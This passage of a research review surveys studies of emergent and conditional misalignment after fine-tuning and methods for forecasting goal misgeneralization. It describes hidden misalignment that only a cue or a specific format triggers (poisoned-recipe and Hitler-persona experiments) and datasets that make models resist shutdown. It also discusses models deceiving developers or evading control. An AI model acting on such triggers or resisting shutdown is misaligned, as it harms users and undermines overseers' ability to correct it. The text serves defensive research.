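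In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting parameters, using small models whose pretraining histories differed in known ways. They counted how many students of a teacher that preferred a certain animal were more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

| What teacher and student shared (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
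|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting parameters, but it is much weaker. This is a problem for the idea that the student infers who wrote the numbers. If any competent reader could identify the author from the numbers, a model pretrained on the same text in a different order should learn almost as much from them. The results suggest that most of the effect depends on parameter details that the two models share.

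Distance from the student's training prompts is a poor guide to where misalignment spreads. Askin and colleagues used the same misaligned teacher throughout but varied the prompts used to train the student, in one case using mathematics problems. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks it spread to most.

The evidence that models infer an author is better when the training data are meaningful. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on someone's immediate reactions also acquired the core belief from which those reactions had been written. In roles that the training hadn't included, the shift in belief fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size.

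### Misalignment behind a cue

Fine-tuning can change the Assistant's character in only some contexts, so ordinary questions may not reveal the change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions were set at sea. For example, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a bored user on a fishing trip, but never to one on a road trip.

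They found a stronger effect after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, misalignment on standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent in GPT-4o. A system prompt that asked for the answer inside a code template raised the rate to 25 per cent, and to 22 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were insecure. These answers were as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment, whatever the subject of the question.

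The third row of the table of characters has the same pattern. Good answers in conversation are evidence against the character who is malicious everywhere, but not against the one who is malicious only around code. On this reading, adding harmless data teaches the model when to act maliciously. The effect of adding more data doesn't fit a strict Bayesian learner, though. For such a learner, harmless conversation alone should never have reduced misalignment under the code template, but it had fallen to 0.41 per cent after 10,000 further harmless examples. The good behaviour therefore also spread to the code template to some extent.

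Some cues are unrelated to the meaning of the training data. In their work on weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the trained model took on Hitler's identity only when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as an inoculation. When asked its name in the unusual format without a system prompt, the inoculated model almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without the inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated model claimed to be Hitler nearly 100 per cent of the time.

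The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to claim to be Hitler again at substantial rates, even though it means the opposite of the original prompt. So did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. An inference about who is speaking should depend on the instruction's meaning, but these results followed its wording. The rates also varied widely between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

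GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but gave them 7.1 per cent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, as the training prompts had. This contradicts the prediction of no change in the last row of the table. In these experiments, resemblance to the training context seems to determine when a character appears, and the character then determines what the model does.

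### Do all misaligned models change in the same direction?

The boldest version of the persona account is that different kinds of harmful training all push a model towards the same bad character. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues defined a "misalignment direction" as the difference between the average activations behind misaligned and aligned answers. Directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

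Li and colleagues point out that these datasets all consisted of advice. They repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including versions of the advice data rewritten as code.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
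| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They also removed directions from the activations of an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3 per cent. These datasets therefore don't share a single misalignment direction.

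In their last test, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. If fine-tuning on insecure code gave a model a generally evil character, the model should behave like one prompted to be evil. They measured how harmfulness varied with distance from the insecure-code data in four models. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
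|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| System prompt to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Only the fine-tuned models consistently became less harmful with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

This refutes the idea that the model becomes the same villain in every conversation, but its character could still change depending on context. The prompted models were instructed to be evil whatever the question and had never trained on insecure code, so there was little reason for their harmfulness to depend on how similar a question was to that code. A fine-tuned model has no such instruction, and its prompt may determine which character it adopts. Marks and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since their theory predicts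 a distribution over characters that the conversation can shift further.

Models may also infer different harmful characters from different datasets. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. But two different directions don't necessarily represent two different traits, because according to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona it has adopted.

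One of Li and colleagues' comparisons is still hard to explain by character. The directions for false medical advice written as prose and as code had a cosine of only 0.46, though presumably the same sort of person would write both. False medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos suggest much less similar people, but the directions for these had a cosine of 0.80. Format had more influence than anything we would normally call character. A defender could reply that the model distinguishes a bad adviser from a bad programmer, but if defenders can propose a new character after each result, their account predicts very little.

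### An experiment to separate them

The persona account and Shepard's theory are both Bayesian, but the hypotheses are characters in the first and regions of a psychological space in the second. The two sides disagree about which hypotheses a model has and how plausible each one is before fine-tuning. A distance theorist can also accept that insecure code and contempt for humans are close together in a model's representation space because the same characters produce both.

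To separate the accounts, researchers would have to control what a model learns about characters. A 2026 experiment by Tice and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, is a partial precedent. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse. But the added descriptions change both how often the model reads about bad behaviour and who it associates with that behaviour.

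Researchers could run a cleaner test by pretraining small models on text by invented authors. In one version of the text, 90 per cent of the authors who use a certain unusual spelling would also lie when asked about geography, compared with 50 per cent in a second version and 10 per cent in a third. Authors with normal spelling would make up the difference, so that the total amount of lying stays the same. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same honest recipes in the unusual spelling, and ask it about geography in normal spelling.

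The recipes and the questions are identical in all three cases, so any distance based on the texts alone predicts the same result for each model. The persona account predicts that lying will increase most in the first model and least in the third. It also suggests that if the spelling is the only clue to the author, the model should lie no more often than such authors do in its pretraining data.

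Researchers should also measure distances between the activations for recipes and for geography questions before fine-tuning. If these distances differ between the three models and predict how much each one lies, then the two accounts agree, and the characters explain where the distances come from. If the distances are the same but the amount of lying differs, the distances don't capture something the model learned about authors. If all three models lie equally often, fine-tuning doesn't select characters the way the persona account describes, at least in models this small.

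## Forecasting goal misgeneralization before deployment

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer has the training data, the original model and perhaps the results of earlier runs. Li et al. and Liu et al. made modest but useful forecasts from the original model's activations. Brown and Young used latent policy gradients to predict the preferences of maze agents, but only after fitting their method to other agents. Several other predictors use no measure of distance.

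### Behaviour inside and outside the training topic

Once a model has been trained, its behaviour on the training topic is a good guide to how far that behaviour has spread to other topics. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers (which agree with whatever the user believes) about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate and other settings to produce copies that had learned the behaviour to different degrees. They then measured how often each copy showed the behaviour on the training topic and on others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself repairs.

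Two percentages rarely follow a straight line over their whole range, because neither can go below 0 or above 100. The researchers therefore used the probit transform, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The transformed rates fell close to a straight line:

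probit(rate outside the topic) = α + β × probit(rate inside the topic).

Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe advice in half its answers about medicine, its transformed rate is 0, so the forecast for DIY is −0.8, or 21 per cent. If the medical rate is 84 per cent, the transformed rate is 1, so the forecast is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, or 42 per cent.

In the main analysis, a single line for all five models explained at least 90 per cent of the variance for each of 14 topic pairs. Predicting a new model is harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both, so the higher R² for sycophancy probably reflects greater variation in its rates. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the forecast did worse than always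 guessing the new model's average. OLMo-3-7B was one exception to the common line, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The method requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, and other models trained and tested on the same pair of topics. It does not use the distance between the two topics. A similarity theory could improve on it by predicting α and β from that distance, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not try.

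### The same data can spread differently

Most training settings only moved a model along the line. For example, stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameters, reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. But the slope changed when the researchers trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice.

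Mukherjee and colleagues also compared copies that had nearly the same rate of unsafe advice in their training topic. When that rate was at least 50 per cent, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in other topics by a median of 28 percentage points. At low rates, the difference was often close to zero. Sycophancy spread almost completely with either choice of layers.

The researchers used the same original model and training data whichever layers they trained, so any distance measured before training was also the same. A forecast based only on those distances would predict the same rate outside the topic for both copies, so it would be wrong about at least one. Researchers could in principle use the kernel from the theory of gradient descent to distinguish the copies, because freezing a layer removes that layer's terms from the sum. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't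 calculate kernels, and they leave open why the depth of the trained layers matters.

A forecast also depends on the pretrained model, sometimes in ways that its ordinary performance doesn't reveal. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The models' final losses were within 5 per cent of each other. Yang and Park then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Many models that failed on these questions had learned the training examples just as well as the models that succeeded.

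Yang and Park found that models' activations before fine-tuning helped predict which models would generalize best afterward. They ranked the models by how well a simple linear method could read the relevant information from those activations. The top tenth contained 7 of the 15 models that later generalized best, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The models were tiny and the experiment measured a skill rather than a goal, but the result suggests that models that perform similarly before fine-tuning may respond to it differently.

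### Reading the data

Another approach is to have a person or a language model read the training data and predict its side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets, found by automated search, that change a model's behaviour in ways their content doesn't suggest. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

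The researchers took 64 of these datasets and asked 21 machine-learning researchers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause.

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The middle column overstates the forecasters' skill, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. About 67 per cent of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always predicted shutdown resistance would have scored higher than the human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol usually predicted it when it missed the intended behaviour. The last column is a better test of whether a forecaster understood a particular dataset, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better than the human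 forecasters on that measure. Both might do better on ordinary data, since the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to guess.

Choosing from a list is easier than judging whether a particular failure will occur. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception. A forecaster's score was how often it rated a random case where the failure appeared as riskier than a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that read 100 training examples scored 0.48 to 0.65. When half the cases were failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49 per cent of the time.

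Chen and colleagues reached 0.80 with a simple statistical formula that combined four numbers. The first two were how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the original model already showed it. For the other two, a language model inspected the dataset and scored how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. The formula used the score for the failure in question and the highest score for any failure, and it relied almost entirely on the highest score.

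The best predictor of whether a dataset would cause deception was therefore how strongly it encouraged any kind of misbehaviour, not just deception. This fits better with the idea that bad data change a model's general character than with the idea that behaviour spreads to the most similar cases. However, the two scores are closely related, so the formula can't separate their effects cleanly. The researchers also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in open conversation.

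A third method uses the original model's activations to simulate the effect of training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the activations that the training examples produce, then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They tested the method on datasets that give a model a preference without mentioning that preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

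| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The forecast got the direction right in three of four cases, but it was far too low for Reagan and wrong about New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the best result over a range of multiples, and a developer might not know in advance which multiple to trust.

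In reinforcement learning, there may be no example answers to read before training, because the model writes its own. A developer could instead sample answers from the original model and check which traits correlate with higher reward. In the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, such traits became more common, while traits that correlated with lower reward became rarer. A trait that no available action displayed could not change. This method predicts which traits training will strengthen, but a developer would need another method to predict how far those traits will spread to new situations.

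### One test is weak evidence about another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that does well in one unfamiliar setting also does well in others. The researchers fine-tuned seven models to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and tracked each model's accuracy on seven other datasets during training. Those scores could rise together simply because the model was getting better at the training task, so the researchers predicted each score from the model's accuracy on that task and compared only the differences between the actual and predicted scores.

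Doing better than expected on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, with no consistent pattern. Results on the same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT was right 86.0 per cent of the time on one of the new datasets and 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50.

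This is compatible with the straight lines Mukherjee and colleagues found, because those lines describe the part of the relationship that Boglioni and colleagues removed. A model that has learned a behaviour strongly will tend to show more of it in every topic. But if it shows surprisingly little in one new topic, the same may not be true of the next. The models Boglioni and colleagues used are old and learned from at most 128 examples, so newer models may be more consistent. Until someone shows that they are, developers need to test each important kind of situation separately.

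### A forecast for one model

Suppose an airline plans to fine-tune a language model on 5,000 customer-support conversations. In every one, the assistant fixes the customer's problem, the customer thanks it, and the assistant closes the case.

The airline would begin by listing goals that fit these conversations, such as fixing the problem, winning the customer's thanks and closing the case. No theory ensures that such a list is complete, but a language model can help extend it. When Ye and colleagues had a language model list four possible side effects for each of their datasets, none matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets. This evidence only partly supports the step, and we don't know how much better such lists would be for ordinary data.

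Next, the airline needs situations in which the goals call for different actions.

| Situation | Fix the problem | Win thanks | Close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer says thank you, but the refund has failed | Report the failure | Accept the thanks | Close the case |
| Only a false promise would please the customer | Refuse to make it | Make it | Whichever ends the conversation sooner |
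| The refund will take three days to arrive | Keep the case open | Reassure the customer | Close the case |

This step has the strongest support. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal example in which two accounts of an agent fit the same observations but imply different best decisions after the environment changes. More conversations like the original 5,000 could not distinguish the airline's three candidate goals either. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin in CoinRun to find out whether their agent was pursuing it.

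To measure distances, the airline could then run the original model on the training conversations and on the three possible replies to each new situation, and record the activations. It should choose the layer and the distance measure beforehand, because Li and colleagues found that the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the average cosine distance from the training conversations is 0.20 for replies that win thanks, 0.22 for replies that fix the problem and 0.40 for replies that close the case. Existing experiments support using such distances to rank broad kinds of cases, but they have not tested whether distances to competing replies predict which goal a model adopts.

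The evidence is weakest for the prediction itself. The distances suggest that closing the case is the least likely goal, but they barely distinguish the other two. With Liu and colleagues' persona vectors, a developer comparing two effects of training would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and less often when the two forecasts are nearly equal. The airline might therefore assign a probability of 45 per cent to winning thanks, 40 per cent to fixing the problem and 15 per cent to closing the case. These figures are a judgment, and no published formula would produce them. The airline should write them down before training, along with the results that would prove them wrong.

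Finally, the airline would train several copies with different random seeds and count what each one does in the situations where the goals diverge. If most copies make the false promise, the airline has learned something it could not have learned from any measure of distance. It could also estimate how often such behaviour will occur in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that simulated deployment gave informative estimates of how often models misbehaved after release. The method still worked when they started the simulations from public collections of chats, so researchers outside a company can also use it. There is good evidence for testing in the situations it covers, but Boglioni and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume much about other situations.

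### Rare situations far from the data

Goal misgeneralization may be hardest to forecast in the situations that matter most, such as when a model could deceive its developer or evade human control. These opportunities may be rare, and the model's training data may contain almost nothing similar.

Generalization gradients are nearly flat at large distances. The exponential e^(−d) falls by 63 percentage points between distances of 0 and 1, but by only 0.02 points between 8 and 9. In theory, a response at distance 8 is still *e* (about 2.7) times as strong as one at distance 9, so a model that could compare tiny strengths exactly would select the nearer goal. But some measured curves level off far above 0.01, and a floor of even 0.01 would reduce the ratio to 1.02. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on the height of the floor, which Shepard's theory doesn't predict.

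A forecast can be accurate on average and still miss rare failures. An error of 10 percentage points is small when estimating whether a model gives unsafe advice 20 or 40 per cent of the time, but far too large when a developer needs to keep a behaviour below one case in 10,000. Predictions can also correlate strongly with a model's behaviour overall but fail completely in one unusual situation. The model that took on Hitler's identity only when a question used a certain format could have looked normal in almost any average.

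Some rare failures are predictable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts each have a probability of at least 10^(−6), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 will have a probability of at least about 1.7 per cent.

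Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, so it can forecast a rare failure among familiar kinds of requests but not what a model will do when people start using it for something new.

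Even with more accurate distances, a gradient of any shape would assign the same strength to two goals that are equally near the training data. The airline's model might carry over nearly everything it learned and still be equally likely to tell customers the truth or to please them with a false promise. The line Mukherjee and colleagues fitted can forecast how often a model gives unsafe DIY advice, but not what outcome the model is pursuing when it does.

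### Choosing tests and broadening the training data

A forecast can be useful even if it only helps a developer decide which cases to examine. In Chen and colleagues' test set, about 22 per cent of the cases were failures. If a developer has 1,000 such cases and can examine only 100, a random selection would include about 22 failures. Assuming a forecaster's ratings are normally distributed among both failures and non-failures, the top 100 cases from one that scores 0.80 would include about 66. Even with a score of 0.65, like that of the best directly prompted language model, the top 100 would include about 41.

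Most of the 220 failures would still go undetected, so a low forecast is not a good reason to skip testing. The developer should also spend part of the budget on random cases, which could reveal failures the forecaster consistently misses.

Forecasts can also guide changes to the data. Chen and colleagues used theirs to find and remove risky examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On multiple-choice tests of four models, training on data filtered with their method added the least misalignment, though a simpler filter tied with it on one model. When they audited a model in longer conversations, the benefit was unclear.

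Adding examples may do more than removing them, because the airline's data contain no bad conversations to remove. The data never show what to do when earning thanks and solving the problem require different responses. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, recommends adding examples of the decisions that most worry developers, in many contexts. It compares the training data to an island and uses a network that learns to recognize forks to illustrate several ways of being off it. If the training set has forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training examples all around it. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay, outside the range in one respect but familiar in others. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is far out at sea.

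A single measure of distance from the training examples would miss some of these differences. If a model is trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork and a six-tined fork are both one tine away from the nearest example, but only the four-tined fork has examples on either side. A developer therefore needs to know in which respects a new situation differs from the training examples, as well as how far it is from them.

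The airline could broaden the data by adding conversations in which a customer says thank you before the refund fails, and the assistant reports the failure. It could vary the route, the refund amount and the customer's tone, so that the model doesn't learn to be honest only in one narrow setting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents learned the intended goal once about 1 to 10 per cent of their training levels distinguished it from the alternative. A language model could need quite a different share, but the airline can find out by training copies of the model with different proportions of these conversations.

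The forum post is more cautious about training a model to reach approved conclusions about its own goals. If most of its other training rewards something else, a capable model might later reason its way to a different conclusion, and its earlier answers would have given developers false confidence. Developers face a smaller version of this risk whenever they train on their own tests. The airline should keep some kinds of situations where the possible goals diverge out of the training data, so it can still check whether the model has learned to fix problems or only to give the right answer when a refund fails.
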